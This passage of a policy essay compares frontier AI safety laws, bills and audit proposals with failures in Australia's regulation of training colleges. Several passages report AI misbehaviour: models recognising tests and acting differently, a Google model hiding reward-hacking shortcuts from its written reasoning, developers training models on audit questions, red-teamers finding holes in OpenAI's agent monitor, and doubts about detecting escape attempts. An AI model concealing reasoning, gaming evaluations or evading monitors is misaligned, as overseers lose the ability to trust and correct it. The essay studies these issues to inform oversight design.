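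The public can read the summary published at release and the framework, except for any passages the company has removed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The summary might state that the model did not reach the threshold but leave out the score, the questions and the time the testers spent. Some of this secrecy is sensible, because publishing a good test of knowledge about biological weapons could be dangerous.

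A year later the developer may decide that 60 was too cautious and raise the threshold to 70. California lets it do so if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

A developer would break the law if it skipped a test that its framework promised or made a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general could sue if someone discovered the violation. An honest company with a weak framework would face less legal risk because it would be following its published plan.

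ARI separates two questions that are easy to confuse in this example: whether the developer follows its framework (compliance) and whether the framework is good enough to control the risk (adequacy). It concludes that the state laws do not guarantee adequacy, and proposes that every framework meet minimum federal standards, which the government could raise but not lower.

Australian colleges were in a similar position in the loan years, but an auditor could at least compare a college's training strategy with the national units of competency. California has no comparable standard for what a model must be unable to do.

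In the EU, the regulator sees more. A developer that has signed the Code sends the AI Office its framework and a report on each new model. It must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find any evaluators. The developer still proposes the thresholds but must justify them. The public may see less than in California, because the Code calls for published summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce the risks.

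California and the EU differ more in their penalties than in the duties they impose. California's maximum penalty for each violation is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and 0.002 per cent for one with $50 billion. The EU could fine the larger company up to $1.5 billion. A developer might still take California's law seriously, since it could lose customers or staff if it were sued for breaking a safety promise.

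Letting developers set the thresholds has some justification. They know their models best, as ARI accepts, and a test score written into a statute could become useless within a year. The laws also changed the status of documents that several developers were already publishing voluntarily. Before 2026, a developer that ignored its own framework mainly risked its reputation, but in California it now also risks a penalty.

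### Which kinds of rule these are

The laws combine two of the three kinds of rule that Coglianese and Lazer distinguish.

| Duty | Where it applies | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Write and follow a safety framework | California, New York, Illinois, EU (under the Code) | Management-based |
| Test for dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks | All four | Management-based, since the developer mostly chooses the tests and safeguards |
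| Protect the trained model from theft | All four | Management-based |
| Publish the framework, in full or in part | All four | Process |
| Report serious incidents by a deadline | California, New York, EU | Process |
| Hire an outside auditor | Illinois | Process |

None of these duties is an outcome standard. The figure of 50 deaths only defines which risks the developer's plan must cover. A company whose model caused 60 deaths would have to report the incident and could be sued under ordinary law, but the deaths alone would not show that it had broken SB 53.

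The EU comes closest to regulating results. Its AI Act requires developers to reduce the systemic risks from their models, not just to plan how they will. The Commission can require further safeguards if its own evaluation raises serious concerns. But the Act doesn't define an acceptable level of risk, so the Commission would have to argue each case, much as ASQA would under an Outcome Standard that requires "sufficient time" for practice.

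### What the government can already hold back

The US federal government has some influence over model releases even without a statute. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself, and the White House briefly considered compulsory review of new models. The executive order that followed in June only set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government early access to new models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

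Observers doubted how voluntary this was. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported in July that the review process and the definition of a frontier model were both unsettled. By August, according to ARI, the administration was regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria". This is a stronger control than any state law imposes, but developers cannot tell in advance what they have to show. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that in early December a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

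### The bills in Congress

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft of a federal bill, the Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft might have overridden all three state frontier laws. In July the two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its main duties as risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier requirements for larger developers. According to the newsletter Policy Gradients, the bill would still have taken precedence over new state laws on those subjects.

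Trahan's November revision, which Obernolte has not formally joined, dropped that approach. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the revision sets a federal minimum that states may exceed and adds a category of catastrophic risk for AI that improves itself. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would inspect | What the government could block |
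|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | Dangerous models, but with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Any advanced model that lacks approval for release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Any model that the Commerce Secretary finds unacceptably dangerous |

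The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December, would create a licensing system. Of the three, it is the most similar to the registration of Australian colleges, except that a regulator would approve each model as well as oversee the company. How strict the system is would depend on the test for approval.

The SAFE AI Act would take the most decision-making away from developers. Evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally and before the public could use it, and the model would have to meet safety standards written by the government. In the biological weapons example, officials could set the threshold and run the test themselves. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or how much they put into developing them, and to keep a set level of human oversight. A limit on capabilities would be a rule about results, while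 a limit on inputs such as computing power would be a process standard.

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A company would have to pay for the results, but the draft doesn't specify how to avoid them. As with New Zealand's leaky houses, liability works only if the company can pay.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would start 18 months after it became law, so if it became law in January 2027, most of it would start in July 2028. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would begin almost at once. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) says this power is meant for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", and that companies that break the rules would face civil penalties. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, and the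 other two proposals have none.

States may move first. In November 2026 a report commissioned by Governor Newsom recommended that California be able to cap AI self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns, although CSIS had concluded from laws and bills up to June that compulsory shutdown powers had lost support. On 7 December state senators introduced bills for a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The Trump administration has been hostile to state AI laws and set up a task force in December 2025 to challenge them in court.

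### Australia's decision not to legislate

Australia chose not to pass a special statute. In September 2024 its government had proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings and for general-purpose models, covering areas such as risk management, testing and record-keeping. Nine of them matched an existing voluntary standard. The tenth would have required a conformity assessment, a formal check that the developer or user of a system had met the other nine. The company itself, an outside body or a regulator could have carried out the check, depending on the system.

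In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government dropped the proposal and chose to rely on existing laws, such as those on privacy and consumer protection, and on voluntary guidance. It also announced an AI Safety Institute, which can monitor and advise but has no enforcement powers.

This choice has practical reasons. The leading developers are in other countries, mainly the United States and China, so Australian regulators would find it hard to inspect them. Existing law can still deal with some harm after it happens, as when the ACCC sued colleges for misleading students. But the ACCC sued only after the colleges had collected the money, and the plan gave no Australian regulator the power to examine a frontier model before its release.

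## How audits of AI developers could fail in the same ways

Illinois has passed a law requiring frontier AI developers to hire an outside auditor, and two of the proposals in Congress would also bring in independent inspectors. These audits could have some of the same weaknesses as Australia's. During the loan years, ASQA relied heavily on documents that colleges had written, usually gave notice of its visits, and accepted corrected paperwork as evidence that a college had improved. The education department checked its payments against the colleges' own figures. Auditors of AI developers face versions of all these problems, though some are easier to solve with only a few companies to audit.

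### A proposal for auditing whole companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors check developers' claims about safety and security, and compare developers' practices with relevant standards. The auditors would see confidential information, under rules that protect it. Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that already assess AI models and could gain work from the proposal, but they also know what such assessments are like now. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had only an ordinary user's access, and those with more worked under private contracts whose terms outsiders rarely saw.

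The proposal has eight design principles. Most of them address something that went wrong in Australia.

| Principle | What it would require | Weakness in Australia that it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of risks | Auditors cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI | ASQA did not regulate the brokers who recruited students |
| Whole organisation | Auditors look at every model, the computing hardware and how the company makes decisions | Several agencies each saw part of the problem |
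| Levels of assurance | Each report states how sure the auditor is | A finding of "compliant" looked the same however little the auditor had seen |
| Access | Auditors see models, logs and internal records, and interview staff | Colleges produced the files that auditors read |
| Continuous monitoring | A conclusion lapses when the system changes in an important way | Years could pass between visits |
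| Independent experts | Auditors have no stake in the company and disclose their ties to it | Payment by the audited firm was a minor problem there |
| Rigour | Auditors choose their own methods and keep their tests private | Colleges knew what auditors would ask for |
| Clarity | Reports give the scope, reasoning and limits of the audit | Students could not tell a good college from one that was good at audits |

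The proposal also sorts audits into four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs). The cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | Cost (US dollars) | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, and a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; hidden systems |
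| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal workings, test logs, computing records, staff from several departments | $1 million or more | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Everything the company does, with constant monitoring | Several million a year | Deception that reaches the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections by several teams | Several million a year | Entirely new ways of cheating |

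Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They think AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only with heavy investment.

For now, auditors would work at levels that can catch carelessness but cannot rule out deliberate deception. At AAL-1 they take the company's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2 they can catch a company that reports only its best test results, but they assume that it is not actively deceiving them. That assumption would have been dangerous in Australia, where some colleges invented student files. It may be safer for AI developers, but an audit that relies on the assumption cannot confirm that it is true.

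### Documents and figures from the audited firm

ASQA judged colleges mostly by their paperwork because nobody outside a college tested its graduates. An AI auditor is better placed because it can ask a model thousands of questions and read the answers.

Judging a company by a good result for one of its models may be misleading. Brundage and colleagues call this mistake an "abstraction error" and give several ways it can happen. An auditor might examine the best-known product while staff use a riskier model internally. The company might relax a filter a week after the audit, or secure its public service well but store the model where a thief could copy it. Existing assessments are prone to all of these errors because they concentrate on models and seldom examine how the company manages risk.

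In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, examined Anthropic's argument that two of its Claude models posed very little risk of sabotage. Brundage and colleagues count the review among the first AAL-1 audits. METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not have withstood a developer that tried to game the review.

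A year later METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) went much further, estimating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for 11 weeks, according to a news report, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied the company's internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 times or three times would not have surprised them.

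Anthropic supplied the scores for unreleased models. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR neither asked for nor received access to test those models itself. This resembles the education department's yearly check on loan payments, though METR was in a stronger position because it could question the researchers who understood the numbers and compare the scores with other evidence. It still could not have discovered by its own testing that a score was wrong.

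Staff opinions were a weaker source. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and badly framed questions, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Australia's 2007 quality indicators also relied on opinions and had a similar fault.

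Private documents gave METR a fuller picture than the public had. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, METR read a fuller version in confidence, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate for that indicator, but a reader would have taken it to mean well short of double. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

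### Conclusions without the evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November assessment, and METR wrote that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR had negotiated the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Anthropic explained that the redacted details could help other developers go faster. This is plausible, and a government worried about the pace of AI might well prefer that rivals not learn them.

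The redactions leave readers with little to check, mostly the benchmark analysis, and its result depends on choices about method. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR's conclusion of about twice the earlier pace rests partly on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check.

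Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, had argued six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Without it, Cotra wrote, outside scientists cannot tell a careful evaluator from a friendly one. Employers had the same difficulty with Australian qualifications.

Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the auditor gives the full report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to a regulator, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. A regulator could then compare several auditors' work. But the public would still have to trust the regulator, and the one Australians trusted took years to notice which colleges were growing fastest.

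### Knowing when the auditor will come

ASQA usually agreed on the audit date with the college, and Careers Australia passed an audit shortly after changing its recruitment practices. An AI developer has even more control over timing if the audit is tied to a product launch. The developer decides when the model is ready to test and which version to hand over, and it can change the surrounding software afterwards without changing the model.

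Launches can also be the wrong time to audit, because staff may use a new model for months before customers do, or use one that the company never sells. METR therefore recorded when each model became available to most Anthropic employees.

Under the January 2026 proposal, AAL-2 auditors would verify that the model they tested is the one customers use. At higher levels, software would continuously monitor for changes, and a certificate would lapse if the company altered something important. Unannounced inspections would begin only at AAL-4, which is not yet feasible.

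Placing auditors inside the company is another way to deal with the problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings. Companies will find it harder to mislead auditors who are there every day. But resident auditors may also come to see the company's problems as its staff do, and they stay only as long as the company wants them.

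### Correcting the finding instead of the fault

Many Australian colleges that failed an audit later passed by sending better evidence, without anyone checking whether their teaching had changed. An AI developer could do something similar by training its model on the test it failed.

Suppose an auditor sends a model 200 dangerous requests and the model complies with 40 (the numbers here are invented). The company trains it to refuse those 40. When the auditor repeats the test, the model refuses all 200 requests, but it might still comply with 30 out of 200 new requests of the same kind. Although the training has helped a little, the repeated test makes the problem look solved.

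Brundage and colleagues propose that developers promise not to look at, keep or train on the auditor's questions. Auditors could also plant marked items in their tests to detect later whether a model had trained on them. The same proposal expects auditors and companies to work together, and lets companies fix problems before the results come out. Dangerous faults get fixed sooner this way, but if only the final result appears, readers could mistake a company that failed badly at first for one that had no problems. ASQA's audit form at least had separate columns for the first finding and the one after rectification.

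Fixes are also hard for outsiders to confirm. In 2026 a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR says they found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected the system in use, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR had not verified this. A patch may fix one weakness and leave others of the same type, so the useful check is a second attack by people who do not know what the company fixed.

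### Systems that react to being tested

An AI system may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in ordinary use, a problem that had no equivalent in Australian training. Good test results would then be weaker evidence of how the system behaves with real users.

Training can also change the reasoning that many models write out before they act, which an auditor might read to get round this problem. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published in October 2026, Google described a training run in which it had accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

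The penalty improved the evidence more than the behaviour, much as rectification did in Australia. But nobody at Google was trying to mislead an auditor. Google found the problem itself and published the figures, which the colleges that faked files had no reason to do. An outside auditor who counted only the admitted shortcuts after this training run could have concluded that the model had become much more honest.

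Cotra raises a similar doubt about alignment benchmarks, which are tests of whether a model does what its developers intend. It is hard to tell whether a company has improved the model's behaviour or just taught it to do well on these tests.

### Who pays, and who can withdraw access

The fees that colleges paid ASQA were not a main cause of the Australian failure, because most colleges could not switch to a more lenient regulator. The nearest equivalent to an auditor that depends on its clients for business was the consultant whom a college hired to get it through an audit.

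Auditors' financial dependence on their clients could matter more in AI if developers choose their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues point to Enron and Wirecard, whose accountants failed to stop huge frauds, as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. They say an auditor's fee should never depend on its findings, but recognise that this is not enough because the auditor may still hope to be hired again. Other professions treat a client as a possible threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. There are so few frontier developers that a specialist firm would struggle to stay below that. If it audited only five of them, for equal fees, each would provide 20 per cent. Their proposal calls for auditors to be paid by someone other than the developer at AAL-3, and for progress on alternatives to developer payment by the end of 2026.

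METR avoids this particular conflict. It took no money from Anthropic for the November assessment, although the company let it use its models for free, and it raised commitments of about US$71 million from funders in the six months to August 2026. But it depends on AI developers for access. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and needs each company's permission.

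The assessment suggests how this dependence can weaken an audit. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. The pool of experts is also small. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

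ASQA had a legal right to enter colleges and demand records, but METR has no such right over AI developers. Under Brundage and colleagues' proposal, an auditor would assume the worst when a company refused access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. This might discourage a company from dropping a check halfway through, but only if someone with power over the company reads the report or customers care about it.

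### Few published audits in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people to have an independent auditor test those tools for race and sex bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that the tool will be used.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for audit reports and notices. They found reports at 18 employers (under 5 per cent) and notices at 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace or strongly influence a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider therefore cannot tell an employer that ignored the law from one that was never subject to it.

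The published audits may also be unrepresentative. They compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it recommends 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.75. Nearly all the audits that the students found reported ratios above 0.8. By a common rule of thumb, a ratio below that suggests possible discrimination. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not apply to them. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.75 and still comply.

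New York City did little to check compliance. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. The department had received only two complaints in two years. Few complaints are to be expected, because job applicants rarely know that software has rejected them, much as some Australian students did not know they had enrolled.

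Interviews with 16 experts and practitioners help to explain the poor results. In *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) found that the law had not clearly defined which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor, so auditors, software sellers and employers had settled these questions among themselves.

Frontier AI laws leave less room for this, because they define coverage mainly by training computation and revenue. A regulator with a list of perhaps a dozen companies could also notice a missing report at once. The greater danger is that a company would choose a narrow scope for the audit it publishes.

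### Where the comparison is weak

ASQA regulated about 4,000 providers with 211 staff, or around 12 working days a year per provider. METR's assessment of a single question at one company took about 140 working days. There are few enough frontier developers that auditors could work at each one all year, and at the estimated prices even an AAL-3 audit would be a minor expense for a company spending billions on computers. Australia's worst mistake was to direct most of its audits at the wrong colleges, but auditors would not need a risk score to decide which AI developers to visit.

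Having few developers to oversee also has disadvantages. ASQA could compare a college with hundreds of others, and it could close one with little effect on the country. An AI regulator would have few developers to compare, and a government would find it much harder to shut one whose models run in hospitals, banks and its own departments. The threat of closure may therefore deter large developers less than it deters small colleges.

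AI developers are also paid differently. No government pays them for each person they sign up, whether or not the product works. Customers mostly pay with their own money and can leave, and a business that buys a useless AI system finds out fairly soon. The loan scheme explains much of the scale of the Australian abuse, and AI has no equivalent scheme.

But customers are poor judges of the risks that matter most here, because the victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease may never have used the model. Developers are also racing one another. Brundage and colleagues describe companies pursuing capability, speed and market position while deciding whether their own systems are too risky to release, which can put pressure on safety teams to approve them early. They also warn that a careful developer bears higher costs than a careless one that makes the same claims. The thorough college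 in the earlier example lost students to its rival in much the same way. If only some developers accept audits, they spend time and money that their rivals do not.

Reputation gives some protection. Many Australian colleges were unknown, and operators who lost their registration could reopen under a new name, while a leading AI developer has one name and depends on the trust of large customers and its own staff. After a series of incidents in 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety, according to Cotra. A college paid by the enrolment would have had little reason to slow its enrolments to improve its teaching. But Boeing had a famous name, few competitors and no subsidy per enrolment, and it still produced the 737 MAX. Brundage and colleagues blame commercial pressure and regulators who let the company certify too much of its own work.

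The dishonest colleges also knew that they were not teaching, and an investigator could prove it by interviewing enough of their students. An AI developer, by contrast, may sincerely believe that its model is safe and be wrong. Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to escape human control, and that companies' claims on the subject are too vague to verify. Even an auditor with complete access and no conflict of interest could miss the danger, because nobody yet knows what test would reveal it.

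## Who would check AI developers

A government can examine AI developers with its own staff, or license and supervise private verifiers. Either way, it needs a public body with the money, skill and legal power to notice when something is wrong, and most existing bodies lack at least one of these.

### What the public bodies can see

| Body | How it gets to see models or documents | What it can order |
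|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Developers agree to show it | Nothing |
| US testing centre in the Commerce Department | Voluntary agreements with developers | Nothing itself, though the administration has held up releases |
| EU AI Office | The European Commission can demand documents and test models | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model and fine its developer |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Developers send incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Nothing itself, though the attorney general can sue |
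| New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services | Developers send incident reports, from January 2027 | No power to withdraw a model |

Britain's AI Security Institute is a directorate of a government department. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, and with hiring top technical staff for less than companies pay. But developers share models with it only out of goodwill. In September 2026 the White House asked them to hold new models back until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and the institute did not regain access for 17 days. A gap like this does the most harm just before a release, when a tester's findings could still change the developer's decision.

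The US centre, until recently called CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April the centre's director lost the job within days of starting, and the successor resigned after a few months. The centre has also stopped publishing its research.

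These sums are small compared with what the developers spend. ARI, the advocacy group whose blueprint for federal law appears earlier, would regulate only developers that spend at least $100 million a year on training, which is ten times the centre's budget. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, raised commitments worth seven times the centre's budget in six months. Still, $10 million would provide $2 million for each of five developers, while ASQA had about A$9,500 per college in 2013–14. The centre's lack of legal power may matter more than the size of its budget.

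HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises Britain's institute another £120 million. The same package includes a separate biosecurity laboratory, to which OpenAI and Anthropic will give up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Credits cost a company less than their face value, but the government will still accept a large gift from two firms whose models its institute tests.

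The US centre's independence is less secure. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials would move there. Critics fear that the centre could soften its findings to suit the technology industry, while others expect the move to bring it prominence and money. The White House wants to keep the United States ahead in AI, and bad test results could hinder that. Australia's education department had a similar conflict, and it put loan enrolments ahead of preventing abuse. A bill that a House committee advanced in June would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

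Even a well-funded regulator needs something it can inspect. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) lists the conditions that let American drug regulators approve medicines. The regulator can identify each product and firm, sees trial results on roughly the same schedule as the company, knows most of the harms to look for, and has a manageable number of firms to oversee. Frontier AI meets the conditions about firms fairly well, but developers change their models often, can use them in-house without the regulator knowing, and cannot yet measure some of the worst risks.

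Drug companies also have a reason to be honest with the regulator, because their profits depend on approval of the next medicine. AI developers that release new models every few months would have the same reason if each release needed approval. Australian colleges lacked this reason because their loan approval lasted as long as their registration.

### Licensing private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2023. Under their plan, the government licenses several private regulators. Each company must choose one but may switch. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency, and may use AI for some of the checking.

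Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary system based on this idea in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A legislature would create a commission of officials and outside appointees to license private bodies that are technically and legally credible and independent of the industry. Each body would publish its own safety standards. A developer that joined one would be audited every year, and in return nobody could sue it for harm caused by users who misuse its models.

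If a criminal used a certified model to empty people's bank accounts, the victims could sue the criminal, but they could sue the developer only if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. They could also sue the developer if the model escaped from the company's own computers and stole the money by itself.

Ball argues that nobody sues a telephone company when a fraudster uses the phone, and that without similar protection from lawsuits for AI developers, judges and juries with no expertise would set the first safety standards case by case. The comparison is imperfect because a developer can train its model to refuse requests for help with fraud, while a telephone company has little say over what callers discuss.

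ARI's blueprint gives verifiers a smaller role. Government examiners would do all the work at first, because ARI sees no healthy market of verifiers today. If one emerged, each developer would undergo two examinations in each of five risk areas, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, one by the government and one by a verifier of the developer's choice. Eventually, a verifier assigned by the government could replace the government's own examination, although officials would always do some of the work. Only the government would judge whether a developer's safety framework was good enough.

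An Australian training provider was also a private body licensed to certify other people, so its position can be compared with both designs.

| | Australian training provider | Verifier under Ball's framework | Verifier under ARI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves it | ASQA or a state regulator | A government commission | The federal government, separately for each risk area |
| Who chooses it | The student | The developer | The developer, with a second one assigned by the government |
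| Who pays it | Often the government, through loans | Left open | Developers, through a fund the regulator runs |
| What the customer gains | A qualification | Protection from some lawsuits | No legal protection |
| Who supervises it | ASQA, through audits | The commission, through audits and renewal of the licence | The government, which also does some examinations itself |
| How it loses approval | ASQA cancels its registration | The commission revokes its licence, and all its clients lose protection | The government withdraws accreditation |

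The revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, two of the proposals before Congress, would also rely on independent verification organisations. The White House may move first with a looser arrangement. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the Director of National Intelligence may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. The White House body behind this plan has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). Its 31 December deadline for developers to hire auditors therefore comes before any federal statute on who is fit to audit them. New York City's law on hiring software was vague about who was fit to audit, and the companies and auditors decided for themselves.

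In Britain, Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that the national accreditation service certify private firms that meet requirements the AI Security Institute helps to set. They also want the institute to help British firms win business in an industry that the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. An institute with both jobs might hesitate to ask for requirements that most British firms would not meet. Having a separate body certify the firms reduces this danger, but the institute would still influence the requirements.

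### Competing to sell a certificate

Two licensed verifiers might compete as follows. The figures are invented.

| | Thorough verifier | Quick verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | $3 million | $1 million |
| Time before the certificate | Four months | One month |
| What it examines | Released and internal models, staff, records | The released model |
| Legal protection for the developer | Full | Full |

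A developer that expects its new model to earn $200 million a month saves $2 million in fees by choosing the quick verifier and gets $600 million of sales three months sooner. Even an honest developer could prefer this, because three more months of questions look like waste if it sincerely believes its model is safe. The thorough verifier then has to work faster or lose clients, just as careful Australian colleges had to compete with very short courses.

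No government pays for AI certificates the way Australia's government paid for training enrolments, so the closer precedent is the licence training that New South Wales's anti-corruption commission investigated. Those students knew what they were buying, as AI developers would. Developers could also easily find out which verifier was least strict.

Developers might still choose a strict verifier. Ball expects them to depend on their reputations when they sell to large companies, especially in regulated industries, and a respected certificate would help. These customers would probably care most about risks to themselves, such as a leak of their data. They have less reason to pay extra for a verifier that looks hard for ways the model could help a stranger make a weapon.

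Ball's system has a further limit because joining is voluntary. A developer that expects lawsuits over misuse to cost it $50 million a year will not join if a verifier's fees and safety demands cost $80 million. The value of the legal protection therefore limits how strict any verifier can be, however dangerous the models become. The protection also removes the expected lawsuit costs that gave the developer a reason to prevent misuse, and the verifier's standards would have to make up for that. ARI avoids both problems by making examination compulsory and giving no immunity for passing it.

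### Results, removal and liability

Supporters of private verification say governments can guard against lax verifiers by setting targets for results, leaving the methods to the verifiers, and removing those that perform badly. They add that governments can hold careless companies liable.

Ball suggests that lawmakers could eventually judge verifiers by the number of incidents involving the developers they certify. This could work for common harms such as fraud, but not for rare disasters. Suppose that a careful verifier's clients have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a lax verifier's clients have a 5 per cent chance. After five years, the careful verifier would have a 95 per cent chance of a clean record, and the lax one 77 per cent. The regulator could not use these records to tell the verifiers apart until a catastrophe had happened. ASQA also lacked independent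 results to judge by.

Ball's main safeguard is that the commission can revoke a lenient verifier's licence if one of its clients causes serious harm. Every other client then loses its protection too, so developers have a reason to avoid verifiers with a reputation for leniency. The rule can be harsh, since a careful developer could lose its protection because of another company's mistake, much as Australian students lost certificates when their college turned out to be fraudulent. Unlike the students, developers have the expertise to check a verifier before they sign.

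The penalty becomes harder to use as a verifier gains clients. A commission might readily close a verifier with one small client, but it would hesitate to close one that serves half the industry, because that would expose all those developers to lawsuits on the same day. Ball calls the power a "blunt instrument" and intends it only for serious misconduct. Milder sanctions, such as a ban on taking new clients, would be easier to use early.

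ASQA's record suggests that the power to revoke registration is not enough. Its routine audits seldom led to a college losing its registration, while its audits of colleges it already suspected often did. A commission that read only its verifiers' own files would have the same trouble spotting bad verifiers as ASQA's routine auditors had spotting bad colleges.

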